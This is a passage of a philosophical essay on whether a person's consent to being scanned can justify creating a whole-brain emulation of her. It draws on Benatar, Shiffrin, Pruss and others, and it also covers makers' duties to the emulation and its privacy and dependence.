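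Ending its life also cannot undo what has already happened to the emulation. It must first wake, learn where it is and consider whether it wants to go on, and these may be the worst days of its life. Similarly, Wealthy would not mend Unlucky's arm by offering to take back the gold. The emulation has Ana's fear of death and her habit of thinking about the people who would miss her. The maker could delete that fear before the first run, but would then be creating someone who cared less about staying alive.

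Unlike a human being, an emulation could save its current state, stop, and leave instructions for someone to resume the run in fifty years. If resuming continues the same life, as waking continues a sleeper's, the emulation will have escaped its circumstances for those fifty years without dying. But it would have to trust someone to keep the file safe and restart it, and people who doubt that separate runs can belong to one being may think that it never comes back.

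All this assumes that the emulation can stop its own run. A company that relied on its work would have a reason to prevent that. Even a clinic that respected every request to stop would have the original recording, and if it ran that again, someone new would wake with the same memories and face the same decision. Being able to stop gives an emulation less to complain about, mainly because it keeps the worst lives short, but the decision to create the emulation is still made by the clinic and not by the emulation itself.

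### Lives worth starting and lives worth continuing

Benatar would say that the possibility of leaving bears on whether a life is worth continuing, not on whether it is worth starting. People who already exist usually have an interest in going on, so their lives must become very bad before death is preferable. Someone who has never existed has no such interest, and far less harm is enough to count against creating them. Benatar concludes that no life is worth starting, though many are worth continuing.

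In *Every Conceivable Harm*, Benatar supports the second half of that conclusion with an asymmetry between pleasure and pain. The table shows how this asymmetry applies to the emulation.

| | If the emulation exists | If it never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad |

Benatar calls the absence of pain good in the sense that it is better than the pain would have been, judged by the interests of the person who would have felt it. He says the absence of pleasure is not bad if nobody exists to be deprived of it. Never existing therefore has an advantage over existing and no disadvantage. It follows that a life of a thousand happy years with one headache would be a harm to whoever lived it.

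This reasoning does not depend on consent. Benatar would still hold that coming into existence had harmed the emulation even if it could somehow have agreed in advance. The asymmetry does not apply on the same-person view, because Ana already exists. If she is dying and the clinic does nothing, she loses the pleasures she would have had.

Benatar defends the asymmetry by arguing that it explains several common judgements. Most people think there is a duty not to create someone who will be miserable, but no duty to create someone who will be happy. They are sad about suffering in distant places, but not about the absence of happy people on an empty island. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz prefers a symmetrical account, in which the absence of pain is merely not bad and the absence of pleasure is merely not good. Harman thinks Benatar confuses two kinds of goodness, since the absence of pain may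 make the world better but cannot be good for a person who never exists. Another reason to doubt the asymmetry is that few people would think an afternoon's headache could outweigh a thousand good years. Supporters of the consent argument do not need to settle this dispute.

The distinction between starting and continuing a life need not depend on the asymmetry. Many people with chronic pain want to go on living but would hesitate to conceive a child who was certain to have it. Suppose a life is worth continuing if it is above zero but worth starting only if it is above 50. Ana is dying, and her emulation would have the ache from the earlier example, which puts its life at 40. The recording, the computer and every later experience are the same either way, but 40 is enough if the clinic is continuing Ana's life, as the same-person view holds, and too low if it is starting someone else's, as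 the new-person view holds.

The distinction applies less clearly to a healthy Ana. Her life will continue whether or not the clinic runs the model, so on the same-person view she is deciding whether to add a second strand to that life. She might reasonably refuse to add one at 40, although she would accept a life at 40 if the alternative were death.

Metz rejects the two standards and would allow people to start any life that would be worth continuing, and no other. An emulation at 40 would then pass whoever it turned out to be, so this part of the dispute about identity would no longer matter. Benatar replies that Metz's principle only restates the common view about duties to create people without explaining it. That may be so, but a principle can be correct without explaining anything, and Metz's avoids the awkward result that no life, however happy, is good enough to start.

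Anyone who keeps Benatar's distinction must also accept that the verdict changes suddenly. They should try to stop the clinic from running the model, but once it has run for a minute, they should object to switching it off. Pregnancy has a period in between, since Benatar thinks an early foetus has no interest in its own future. The emulation has no such period, because it wakes already having Ana's plans for the summer.

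### Harm to people who do not exist yet

People sometimes complain that they did not ask to be born. In the IEET essay, Rothblatt replies that nobody has a right to decide whether to be born, because such a right would be "temporally illogical". A person would have to exist already to exercise it. This would also apply to the emulation on the new-person view, but on the same-person view, Ana already existed and the clinic asked her.

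Supporters of the consent argument start from the premise that nobody can consent to being created, but they deny that this makes creation permissible. An unconscious patient cannot consent to cosmetic surgery either, but that does not make it permissible to operate. Rothblatt's own proposal that a guardian should consent for the new being would be unnecessary if creating someone raised no question of permission.

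The unconscious patient exists, so there is someone whose rights the surgeon would violate. A defender of Rothblatt could say that when a clinic is deciding whether to run a recording, there is nobody yet for it to wrong. Pruss (2026), in *Antinatalism and proxy consent*, gives the counterexample of someone who builds a robot that will lie dormant for 25 years, then choose a 20-year-old at random and forcibly perform surgery that radically changes their appearance. Every possible victim is still unborn when the builder finishes, yet the builder violates the autonomy of whichever one the robot chooses.

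The robot's victim, however, would have existed anyway, like the child who steps on Parfit's broken glass. The emulation would not have existed without the clinic, so Pruss's example is most useful for objecting to harms the clinic could have avoided, such as a painful test of the emulation's nerves. It is less clear that the emulation can object to having Ana's memories or depending on a computer, because it could not have existed without either.

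To bring the example closer to creation, suppose the builder also stores a frozen embryo and instructs the robot to raise the resulting child and operate on them at 20. The builder would not otherwise have stored the embryo, so the victim exists only because of the plan. This hardly seems to excuse the builder, since giving someone life does not entitle the giver to do whatever they like with it. But even here the harm comes from one act, the surgery, that the robot could have omitted. According to the consent argument, creating someone is wrong even when the only harms are those that come with any life, and neither version of the robot example shows that such harms violate anyone's autonomy.

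Harrison thinks non-existence counts against creating people. In his view, a duty requires a possible victim, someone who would suffer if another person failed to carry it out. If the clinic never runs the recording, no emulation exists to miss out on a happy life. If it does, somebody will exist who suffers. On the new-person view, the only loss from caution is Ana's disappointment. But if she is dying and the same-person view is correct, caution does have a victim, because she loses her life.

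Some antinatalists claim that parents cannot consent on behalf of a child who does not exist. Pruss, who did not invent the robot to support antinatalism, replies that by the same reasoning parents could not violate that child's autonomy. Pruss thinks both claims are false. If someone can wrong a person who does not yet exist, someone may also be able to consent on that person's behalf.

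## Can the scanned person speak for the emulation?

If the new-person view is correct, the emulation has not agreed to anything, but proxy or hypothetical consent might replace its own, as they do for patients who cannot decide. Some philosophers think a person's later approval can also count. Ana knows what her emulation will like and fear better than any parent knows a future child, so she should be able to speak for it if anyone can.

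### Consenting for someone who cannot

Pruss uses proxy consent to answer the antinatalists. When a child needs a dangerous operation, doctors normally ask the parents for consent. If parents can accept the risks of surgery on a child's behalf, it seems they can also accept the risks of being alive.

An antinatalist might reject proxy consent and hold that nobody may make such serious choices for another person. Pruss replies with the case of a child who will die of a gangrenous leg unless it is amputated. Few people would let the child die on the grounds that only the child may choose to live without a leg. Pruss adds that the parents' permission would be enough even if the child were unconscious and would die painlessly, so the reason for amputating is not just to prevent a painful death.

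Parents can also give permission before a child exists. Pruss imagines a couple who, afraid of forgetting the paperwork, sign one form permitting an amputation for gangrene in any child they have now or later. It hardly matters if the child who needs the amputation did not exist when they signed, which suggests that the timing of Ana's signature is no obstacle either.

Parents can consent to a young child's amputation even though it lasts into adulthood, so they may also be able to consent to a child's birth even though the child will become a competent adult who never agreed to it. Pruss points out that if parents could consent only to what happens before a child is competent, then, absurdly, a couple could have a child certain to die painlessly at four but not one who would grow up.

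But the amputation saves the child's life, so it satisfies Singh's principle that one may seriously harm an unconsenting person only to spare them a greater harm. When parents agree to a harm that prevents no greater one, it is usually minor, such as two years of braces to straighten healthy teeth. Pruss's cases show that a proxy may sign in advance and may make a decision that affects someone's whole life, but not that a proxy may accept serious harms on someone's behalf for the sake of benefits.

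A proxy's authority also ends once the patient can decide, and the emulation can decide once it wakes. So Ana could speak for it, at most, about whether the clinic should run the model and in what conditions. If the clinic wanted to test the simulated nerves on the second day, it would have to ask the emulation.

### A proxy who wants the emulation made

In the IEET essay, Rothblatt holds that anyone who consents for someone else must have that person's best interests in mind and must not be concerned mainly with the success of an experiment. Ana would find this difficult because she wants the emulation, may have paid for it, and will feel none of its pain after a non-destructive scan. Parents want their children too, but most expect to live with them for years and to suffer when their children do, while Ana may never meet her emulation. The clinic has an even clearer conflict of interest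 because it sells the procedure.

Rothblatt would let a guardian, such as a research review board, a lawyer or a "certified cyberpsychiatrist", give consent. The guardian could, for example, make consent conditional on staff putting the emulation into a sleep mode if instruments detected a serious problem, and on deciding beforehand what would happen to it after the experiment.

A review board is an odd choice to consent on an emulation's behalf. Boards normally decide whether researchers may invite people to join a study, and those people then decide for themselves. If one board did both jobs, nobody independent of the board could refuse an experiment it had approved. A separate guardian for each emulation would be safer, especially since Rothblatt accepts that testing may inadvertently create "some tortured minds", just as some drugs prove dangerous after regulators have approved them.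 A board might tolerate a few such cases for the sake of thousands of later emulations, but a guardian with only one emulation to protect could not.

Even a conscientious guardian would have trouble judging the emulation's best interests. A patient may be worse off if a guardian refuses an operation, but if the guardian refuses to let the clinic run the model, the emulation never exists. Unless being created can benefit someone, the guardian has no reason to agree for the emulation's sake, and any reason to go ahead must come from Ana or the clinic. The guardian would be more useful in setting conditions, since it is much easier to judge what would make an emulation's first week better or worse.

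Rothblatt also predicts that the first conscious copies will have little or no formal protection while developers are working on them, because regulators will regard them as "just code". If so, nobody would appoint a guardian when the risks were greatest.

Rothblatt instead proposes that people donate their data to research after hearing a full account of the risks. If the emulation is a new person, this resembles donating sperm or eggs. The donor permits the clinic to use the material but does not consent to anything on behalf of the resulting child.

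When an adult patient cannot decide, doctors often ask relatives what the patient would have chosen, as well as what would be best. Ana is an excellent source on what the emulation would likely choose, even if she is a poor judge of whether the clinic should go ahead. A guardian could question her and still make the decision, much as a judge may hear evidence from a relative who stands to inherit.

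### What the emulation would have said

*The Hypothetical Consent Objection to Anti-Natalism* distinguishes hypothetical consent from express and tacit consent. People consent expressly when they give a clear sign, such as raising a hand. They consent tacitly when they stay silent although they could easily object, as when a lecturer asks whether anyone minds staying a few minutes longer and nobody objects. Hypothetical consent is for people who cannot consent in either of these ways.

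There are two ways to work out what someone would have agreed to. The objective way is to ask what any reasonable person would accept. For this, Singh borrows a test from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing principles without knowing their place in society. The subjective way is to ask what this particular person would accept, given their aims.

Supporters of the objective approach can point to cigarette taxes and compulsory schooling, which restrict people's freedom for the sake of goods that everyone arguably ought to want. Singh replies that these measures prevent harm, since smoking causes illness and a lack of schooling can damage someone's whole life. These examples support the idea that people would agree to harm that prevents greater harm, but not that they would agree to serious harm in exchange for benefits alone. The clinic can offer the emulation only benefits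 of this kind.

The philosopher Rivka Weinberg defends parents differently, arguing that paternalism is justified because children have no right to give or refuse consent. Singh objects that parents would still need a good enough reason to impose serious harm. Weinberg's defence would not apply to the clinic anyway, because the emulation is a competent adult as soon as it wakes.

The subjective approach is much more promising for emulations than for children. Singh doubts that parents can predict what a child would accept, because siblings often want different things and children often don't turn out as their parents expect. Singh also considers a version of the gold-dropping case in which Wealthy knows the islanders so well that he is almost certain they would take the risk. Singh grants that this near-certainty might affect whether Wealthy acted wrongly, or at least how much he owes Unlucky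 for the broken arm. Ana is much more like this well-informed Wealthy than like a parent.

Shiffrin's rule also allows Ana's evidence to count. Shiffrin presumes that people would accept harm that spares them something worse, and that they would refuse harm that merely benefits them. She applies these presumptions where "we lack specific information about the individual's will", and she allows evidence to overturn them. Ana can supply a great deal of this information. Someone who accepts Shiffrin's account could therefore think that the lack of consent is a weaker objection to making Ana's emulation than to having a child.

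However, when the clinic asks Ana on its form whether it may make an emulation of her, she answers as someone who expects to go home afterwards. To find out what the emulation would have said, the clinic should ask whether she would agree to wake in software and stay there while somebody else went home to her husband. She could refuse that even if she had sincerely agreed to have an emulation made.

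Shiffrin also asks whether the person's consent must be certain, rationally required or only likely. Suppose nine out of ten emulations of people who gave Ana's answers would have agreed to be created. The clinic could truthfully say that each one's consent was likely, but one in ten would still have refused.

### Approving of one's own creation

Endorsement is a person's later approval of something done to them. Singh distinguishes it from consent because it is an attitude and not an agreement with anyone. Someone under threat may go along with a demand without approving of it.

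DeGrazia has argued that people may have a child if they have good reason to expect that the child will be glad to exist and will not be deluded about it. Metz, in *Contemporary Anti-Natalism, Featuring Benatar’s Better Never to Have Been*, notes that such a principle seems to support having children, since most people are glad to be alive.

*Pessimism and Procreation* takes the idea further, arguing that having children would often be permissible even if most people would have been better off never existing. In its main example, you are watching a meteor shower while your ill father sleeps. If you wake him, his headaches and nausea will last longer, and he will sleep through a sunrise he would have enjoyed just as much. He will be worse off, but you know him well enough to be confident he will be glad you woke him. Many people would think that you may wake him, and that it would be paternalistic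 to put his health before what he cares about.

In this account, the father's approval weakens the reason not to wake him, so your wish for company can be enough to justify waking him, but his approval is not itself a reason to do it. Similarly, if a clinic expected emulations to be glad they were made, that would weaken one objection to making them, but the clinic would still need a reason of its own.

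Approval does not always have this effect. The table shows how the exceptions would apply to Ana's emulation.

| Why the approval might not count | Waking the father | Making Ana's emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has good reason to expect it | You are only guessing that he will be glad | Nobody has ever lived as an emulation, so the clinic is relying on Ana's prediction |
| The suffering is too great | Waking him brings on a week-long migraine | It is in agony, although it still says it is glad to exist |
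| It depends on ignorance | He does not know that losing sleep will make him more ill | It is glad only because it wrongly believes that it is Ana |
| It is inappropriate | He hates himself and is glad to suffer | It has Ana's belief that she deserves a hard life |

The more someone cares about a thing, the more suffering their approval of it can excuse. Few people care about anything more than their own lives, so the paper concludes that parents may create someone even if doing so considerably harms that person's welfare.

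The paper also explains why people might reasonably approve of something that made them worse off. Suppose someone learns that they were nearly swapped with another baby at birth, and that the other life would have been better, with kinder friends and greater achievements. Most people would not wish the swap had happened, because they are attached to the friends and family they have. They can be glad to have been born for the same reason, since otherwise they would have had none of the people and projects they love.

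A newly woken emulation cannot reason this way, because the people it loves are part of Ana's life, not its own. It will eventually form its own attachments and may then be as glad to exist as anyone else, but its approval is likely to be weakest in the first few weeks.

Metzinger, in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, gives a reason to distrust even settled approval. In his thought experiment, a superintelligence concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth, and that evolved creatures cannot realise this because of their "existence bias". Ana's emulation would inherit that bias from her. *Pessimism and Procreation* replies that bias threatens beliefs more than approval. You may be mistaken in thinking your daughter's gymnastics routine was the best in the competition, but not in liking it most.

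DeGrazia (2015), in *A reply to critics of Creation Ethics*, also sets a condition separate from approval, which is that would-be parents must generally be able to expect their child's basic needs to be met. He allows exceptions for parents whose circumstances are beyond their control, such as slaves, partly because it seems unfair to forbid victims of a major injustice to have children. A clinic could hardly claim this exception, because in a country that treated emulations as property, the emulations would be the victims of the injustice.

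### What Ana's enthusiasm predicts

Parents can expect a child to be glad to exist because most people are. *Pessimism and Procreation* cites surveys of 1.3 million people in 51 countries, most of whom said they were at least moderately satisfied with their lives. It also reports that more than 15% of American adolescents and about 4% of adults had seriously considered suicide in the past year, so parents cannot take a child's approval for granted. The paper compares parents to hikers who can be confident of finishing a difficult route if they have prepared well and most similar hikers have succeeded. Nobody has yet lived as an emulation, so Ana has no such record to rely on, but she can say how she feels about living as one, and her emulation will start with the same feelings.

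One practitioner in the survey by McKenzie and colleagues thought that an enthusiast's emulation would by definition stay enthusiastic. The same practitioner thought that the emulation of someone with philosophical doubts would be unhappy to learn what it was, unless that person had made peace with the possibility beforehand. A clinic that accepted this would have good reason to turn doubters away.

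The definition guarantees less than this practitioner suggests. A faithful emulation will react to its situation as Ana would, but Ana has never been in that situation. Someone who has looked forward to a parachute jump for months may still refuse to jump. An emulation could likewise lose its enthusiasm on the first morning and still be a perfectly faithful copy.

Ana may also have been enthusiastic because she expected to survive as the emulation, in which case it will wake up believing that it has survived. When the staff tell it that Ana is at work, it may decide that it continues her life as much as she does, and remain cheerful. Or it may conclude that it is somebody new who can never go home. The clinic could not dismiss either reaction as confused, because philosophers disagree about which conclusion is correct. Ana's enthusiasm would be better evidence if she still wanted to go ahead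 even assuming that the emulation would be someone else.

In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), a willing person's copies change their minds. Paul Durham, who is healthy, makes several software copies of himself, and each chooses to stop soon after waking. He then disables the means of stopping for the next copy, which remembers planning the experiment and finds it cannot get out. In the novel, about 15% of copies of old or dying people choose to stop, usually within hours, but so far every copy of a young and healthy person has.

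Egan invented these figures, so they are not evidence of what real emulations would do. The story is a useful thought experiment because the copies are faithful and still refuse what Durham wanted for them. The two groups understandably differ, since a dying person's copy has nothing to go back to, while a healthy person's copy knows that someone else is still living the life it remembers. Once several of his copies have stopped, Durham can no longer infer much about the next one from his own enthusiasm, because the earlier copies are better evidence.

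A maker can also produce the approval it hopes to find. It could edit Ana's scan so that her emulation enjoyed whatever happened to it, or run the unedited scan several times in slightly different conditions and keep only the happiest emulation. Even if a clinic only allowed unhappy emulations to stop, those still running would mostly be contented, so a survey of them would be misleading.

Keeping only the happiest emulation distorts the evidence but leaves that emulation's approval its own, whereas editing the recording changes the approval itself. We can consistently discount approval that a clinic has edited in, even though evolution also gave human beings a bias towards living, because evolution did not do so to justify creating them. Dougherty traces invalid consent to a fault in the party who wanted it, and a similar rule seems reasonable for approval. The clinic cannot defend making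 an emulation on the grounds that it will be glad to exist if the clinic has also ensured that it will be glad whatever happens. Parents encourage their children to be cheerful too, but they cannot guarantee the result.

### Accepting children and rejecting artificial minds

Someone who objects to making emulations because nobody can ask them first must explain why the same objection does not apply to children. In *Anti‐natalism and the Creation of Artificial Minds*, Chomanski (2021) examines three arguments against creating AI that might be conscious and concludes that each, applied consistently, would make having children morally problematic at best. Antinatalists could accept the creation of some artificial minds, but probably not Ana's emulation, because it would reproduce a human being's capacity to suffer.

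Lang argues that people can consistently accept childbirth and reject sentient AI. In Lang's view, Shiffrin's argument fails against parents but succeeds against the makers of sentient AI, because only parents can reasonably expect the one they create to give "subsequent and undeluded endorsement" of having been created.

An emulation of a willing person has something in common with both, because it has a familiar human mind but will live in conditions that nobody has experienced. Ana's emulation passes Lang's test if having such a mind is enough to make the expectation reasonable, but the first emulations fail it if makers also need to know that similar beings have turned out to be glad.

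The result would also vary between clients. A dying woman who has thought carefully about the possibility that someone else will wake up gives the clinic good reason to expect the emulation's approval. A healthy woman who expects to wake up as herself gives it less reason, and someone scanned against their will gives it almost none. Under Lang's test, Ana's consent matters as evidence of what the emulation will think, not as permission, so a diary where she wrote frankly about living in software might be more useful to the clinic than her signature.

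Requiring approval to be "undeluded" does not by itself rule out approval engineered by the maker. A company could edit a recording so that the emulation knew every relevant fact about its situation and was delighted with it. It might do the same with an AI that copied nobody, which would remove the reason for treating sentient AI differently from children. To preserve the difference, Lang's test would have to discount approval that makers build in. Unedited emulations of willing people would then be among the artificial minds most likely to pass, although nobody would know whether they would be glad until somebody had made the first ones.

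## What the scanned person's consent settles and what the emulation is still owed

Suppose a clinic has gone ahead. Its emulation of Ana has been awake for a month, the tests tire it, and it asks for longer rests between them. The manager replies by producing the form that Ana signed. The emulation could argue that the form has no bearing on its request:

1. Valid consent waives only the claims of the person who gives it.
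2. The emulation is not the person who signed.
3. Ana's consent therefore waives none of the emulation's claims.
4. Ana's consent could affect what others owe the emulation only by waiving its claims.
5. Ana's consent therefore makes no difference to what anyone owes the emulation.

Property law seems to contain an exception to the first premise. A homeowner who grants a neighbour a permanent right of way across the garden also binds later owners, who never agreed to it. The manager could claim that Ana's permissions passed to the emulation in the same way. But a buyer who finds out about the path can offer less or choose another house, whereas the emulation could not turn down Ana's memories. The manager is also claiming a right over a person rather than a piece of land.

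Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest another exception. People hold someone responsible for what they did decades ago, and two copies of a mind can resemble each other more than a person resembles their much younger self. Closely related copies may therefore share some rights and responsibilities, for instance over a reputation or intellectual property. If Ana wrote songs before the scan, she and the emulation might own them jointly, and Ana might be able to license one without asking the emulation. A share of the fee could make up for that, but nothing similar makes up for a painful test that only one of them feels.

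The second premise depends on which theory of personal identity is correct, and Bostrom and Shulman reject the premise in at least some cases. They hold that becoming an emulation can be a way for the original person to survive, much like waking from a coma. But if the emulation is Ana, the manager's reply is still poor, because the emulation can withdraw her consent. The second premise therefore matters mostly for judging what the clinic did before the emulation first objected.

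The third step is easier to accept if we compare an authorized emulation with a stolen one. Suppose the clinic runs an emulation of Ana with her permission, and an employee steals her scan and runs another at home. Both emulations have the same ache and ask someone to stop it. It is hard to believe that the clinic's emulation has a weaker claim to relief because Ana signed a form.

The fourth premise is mistaken. When a couple agree to adopt a boy, they waive none of his claims, but they take on a duty to give him a home. Ana's consent could likewise change what others owe the emulation without releasing anyone from any duty.

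### What Ana's consent still does

Ana's consent matters first of all to Ana herself. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest that governments consider banning some kinds of digital people, such as simulations of living people who have not consented. Ana has good reasons to want such a law, since an emulation would know her passwords and her friends' secrets and could pass for her on the phone. MacAskill and Moorhouse also foresee criminals extorting people by threatening to hurt simulated copies of them or of someone they love. The threat might work even if nobody was sure the copy could feel anything.

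As worded, the ban would not protect people who died without leaving instructions. It also leaves open whose consent a company would need to copy the emulation after it woke. The second copy would know everything Ana knew on the morning of the scan and everything the emulation had learned since. If Ana's privacy gives her a veto over the first copy, the emulation's privacy should give it a veto over the second, and Ana arguably keeps hers too. Bostrom and Shulman say that pirating the software of a digital mind can amount to kidnapping.

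If someone breaks the ban, Ana can demand that the thief pay her and that nobody run the file again, but not that anyone delete the emulation already running. Similarly, a man whose sperm a clinic used without his permission has a serious complaint against the clinic, but it gives him no say over whether the child lives.

A sperm donor does not speak for the child, and in many countries he has no parental duties either. The law there assigns those duties to the couple who wanted the child. If Ana gives her scan to a research bank, which decides years later to run it, she is much like the donor. If she orders an emulation for her own reasons, pays for it and chooses the date, she is like both the donor and the couple.

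In that case Ana's consent adds to what the emulation can claim, because it can hold both her and the clinic responsible for creating it. An emulation made from a stolen scan could hold only the thief responsible. Bostrom and Shulman similarly place a duty to consider an AI's welfare on both its original developer and whoever causes a particular copy to exist.

Ana's answers are also evidence of what the emulation wants, though they are better evidence on its first day than ten years later. The table shows how much of this depends on the theory of identity.

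| What Ana's consent does | Same-person view | New-person view | Parfit's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the scan | Permits it | Permits it | Permits it |
| For running the model | Permits it until the emulation withdraws consent | Waives none of the emulation's claims | Permits it only if psychological continuity gives her authority, as well as a reason to care |
| As evidence of the emulation's wishes | Useful at first | Useful at first | Useful at first |
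| For Ana's own responsibility | Makes her responsible for a choice about her own life | Makes her answerable as a parent is, if she asked for the emulation | Makes her answerable for someone whose future may matter to her as much as her own |

A clinic can therefore ask for Ana's consent to the scan, and learn from her answers, without taking a position on whether the emulation is Ana. But if it uses her consent form to answer a complaint from the emulation, it assumes that the emulation is Ana.

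### Does the emulation owe its makers anything?

A maker might think the emulation owes them, because they gave it life. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, examine this idea by imagining a robot with a fully human range of thought and feeling. It costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After a couple of years, its owner would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription. When the robot objects to being killed for a magazine, the owner calls it ungrateful for the time it has had.

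Some people similarly defend eating humanely raised beef on the grounds that the steer had a good life and the rancher would never have bred it without planning to slaughter it. Schwitzgebel and Garza are unsure whether this argument works for the steer, but they reject it for the robot. They compare the owner to a couple who raise a happy boy until his ninth birthday, then decide they would rather buy a boat. Since they cannot easily find anyone to take him, they kill him painlessly. The couple would have stayed childless if they had known they would have to pay for him until he was 18, but that plainly does not excuse killing him.

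The example matters for any clinic that plans to run an emulation for one year and then delete it. The clinic may be right that it would never have made the emulation on other terms, but the couple could say the same about their son.

Schwitzgebel and Garza allow that duplication might make some difference. If one being splits into five with the same memories, killing one of the five ten minutes later seems to them less of a tragedy than killing a being that never split. The same reasoning might apply to a clinic that deletes four of Ana's five emulations, but it applies less as the five live apart and come to care about different things, and each of the four could be afraid of dying even after ten minutes.

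In their view, anyone who creates an AI, buys and launches one, or takes one over from a previous caretaker takes on a responsibility for its welfare. They consider three relationships as partial models. An employer's duties are usually too weak, except where an AI could manage without its employer and willingly took the job. A parent's duties come closest where a maker supports and shapes an AI as it grows, but the comparison is weaker if the AI has mature judgement from the start, as Ana's emulation does. A god's duties to its creatures may fit best where someone has profound control over an AI's character and surroundings, as the clinic does when it can adjust the emulation's mood or return it to a saved state. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, add the pet owner as a model for makers of artificial life, but this suits simple creatures better than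 Ana's emulation.

Schwitzgebel and Garza hold that a maker who can set an AI's default level of happiness is directly responsible for much of its joy and suffering. If Ana's clinic makes the emulation calmer than Ana, it has edited a person to suit itself, but if it leaves her anxiety in place, it has let someone suffer when it could have helped. An emulation, unlike a newborn, can say what it wants, so the clinic can avoid most of this difficulty by running the recording unedited and asking the emulation on the second day whether it would like to be less anxious.

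### Paying for the emulation and making amends

Bostrom's principle that procreators must make fair provision for those they create does not specify how much is fair. Parents can usually stop paying when a child begins to earn. An emulation with Ana's profession might earn within weeks, but it will need a computer, electricity and repairs for as long as it lives, and nobody knows how long that will be. A fair arrangement might be a fund that covers these costs until the emulation has an income, and again if it loses that income.

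If makers had to provide for everyone they created, it would be harder for them to leave the bill to the public. A client who wanted ten emulations, for example, would first have to pay for ten funds. Bostrom and Shulman point out that minds that can copy themselves quickly and cheaply would soon force a state with a universal safety net to regulate reproduction. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine an AI that splits on 1 November into a million people, who all claim unemployment benefit, vote for the same candidate on 2 November, and merge again the next day.

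Shiffrin's duty to share or relieve a child's burdens requires more than money. Engineers might be able to fix the emulation's ache, but not its longing for Ana's home. Ana could share a little of that burden by visiting and helping it keep up with old friends. After a destructive scan she could not do this, so the duty would fall on the clinic, perhaps with help from her estate. *Future People as Future Victims* builds on Shiffrin's argument to justify longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority. It treats such improvement as restitution to people who will be harmed without their consent.

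Whether a commitment to make amends can justify creating someone is a separate question. In *The Hypothetical Consent Objection to Anti-Natalism*, Singh formulates Shiffrin's idea as an extra condition for permissible harm, which requires whoever imposes the harm to intend beforehand to compensate the victim adequately. Singh then omits the condition, arguing that what people do after harming someone may reflect on their character but cannot change whether the harm was permissible.

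A defender of Shiffrin could reply that the condition concerns what the parents intend when they act, so nothing has to work backwards in time. But suppose Wealthy sets aside money for broken arms before he drops his gold on the island. He is more considerate than in the original story, yet dropping the gold on people who did not ask for it still seems wrong.

An example from Joel Feinberg suggests why. A hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. He owes the owner for the damage even though he did nothing wrong. The danger justified breaking in, but he would owe the same money if he had done it for fun. Both permissible and impermissible acts can require compensation, so a promise to pay it cannot show that an act is permissible. Magnusson also finds the appeal to parents' compensatory duties less persuasive than it first appears. Ana's fund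 therefore doesn't answer the consent argument. People who accept that argument should still want her to set up the fund, because an emulation that nobody should have created needs the money just as much.

### Privacy, hardware and a way out

Sandberg proposes that the emulation itself have strict privacy and either own the hardware it runs on or have legal protection for it, since the hardware is in a sense its body. Encrypted simulation and tamper-resistant hardware might help. Gizmodo's report on Sandberg's work also raises the question of whether an emulation has a right to run in real time. If the clinic ran Ana's emulation at a tenth of normal speed to save electricity, a friend's ten-minute visit would seem to it like one minute.

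An emulation's privacy can conflict with its protection. Encryption keeps strangers out of the emulation's mind, but if the clinic holds the key, encryption also hides what the clinic does there. Bostrom and Shulman think society will need something like child protective services to monitor computers that can house such minds, even privately owned ones. To preserve privacy, they suggest a digital inspector that would have full access to the computer, report whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memories of the visit.

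MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest minimum standards for designing conscious digital minds. Such minds should be able to express their interests freely and accurately, refuse a task for good reasons, and say that they want to leave their circumstances. MacAskill and Moorhouse also raise the possibility of a right to leave some conditions permanently, with a ban on reloading saved copies that had objected to being reloaded.

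This ban would have a gap in Ana's case. If her emulation stops its run and refuses to let anyone restart it, the clinic still has the original scan, which was made before the emulation existed and so contains no objection. The clinic could run that scan again under the same conditions and truthfully say that the new emulation had never refused. A better rule would also stop the clinic from running the scan again until it had dealt with whatever led the first emulation to stop.

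### Living at someone else's mercy

Chomanski thinks an emulation could have a serious problem even if it never suffered gratuitously, because it might depend completely on other people. Chomanski uses a definition from the political philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis, in which one person is vulnerable to another if they need something in order to flourish, lack it, and can get it only from that other person, who may choose to withhold it. Chomanski calls this extreme vulnerability. People are less vulnerable if they have several independent suppliers, if the thing matters less to them, or if the supplier has less freedom to withhold it.

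Ana's emulation needs a running computer. If the clinic owns the only one available and may switch it off at any time, the emulation meets the extreme definition.

An emulation with an adult's mind might depend on others for survival throughout its existence, whereas small children grow out of such dependence. Lifelong dependence would be bad for an adult, and because nobody can ask an emulation before making it, the maker imposes the condition without its consent. Adults often benefit from making themselves vulnerable to friends and lovers, but Chomanski replies that they choose these relationships and seldom need them to stay alive.

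To test whether that makes creation wrong, Chomanski imagines a device that someone could hide in a person's body. Whoever controls it can change the person's moods, intelligence and personality, or kill them instantly. A genie offers to take one of many frozen embryos, which would otherwise probably never develop, and turn it into a child with a good chance of a decent life, on the condition that the child carries the device and a man called Balthasar controls it.

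In the first version, everyone in Balthasar's world always does what justice requires and never puts their own welfare first. Chomanski thinks the genie may make the offer and Balthasar may accept it, because nobody will abuse the power. In the second version, people are thoroughly selfish and often enjoy making others suffer. Making the offer and accepting it are then both wrong. Laws would not help, because the people enforcing them would be just as cruel.

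The device, the embryo and the lack of consent are the same in both versions, and only the people around the child differ. Chomanski therefore concludes that the main question about imposing such vulnerability is how the people in control are likely to use their power. Real people are mostly self-interested but not depraved, so it is uncertain whether making emulations is permissible. The more reliably something restrains the people in control, the stronger the case for making an emulation.

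This is a good reason for regulators to inspect the clinic as well as the consent form. Even if Ana was fully informed and signed freely, the people running the clinic might still neglect her emulation as soon as it stopped being useful.

The first genie case is less decisive than it looks, however. The embryo already exists and will probably never develop unless Balthasar agrees, so his decision can look partly like a rescue, whereas Ana's recording does not need rescuing. Balthasar's power is also open to objection even if he never misuses it. Chomanski later draws on republican political philosophy, on which people are free only if they are not subject to anyone's arbitrary will. Republicans commonly add that a slave with a kind master is still not free. On that view, the child in the first version has a real complaint, though perhaps not one serious enough to make Balthasar refuse.

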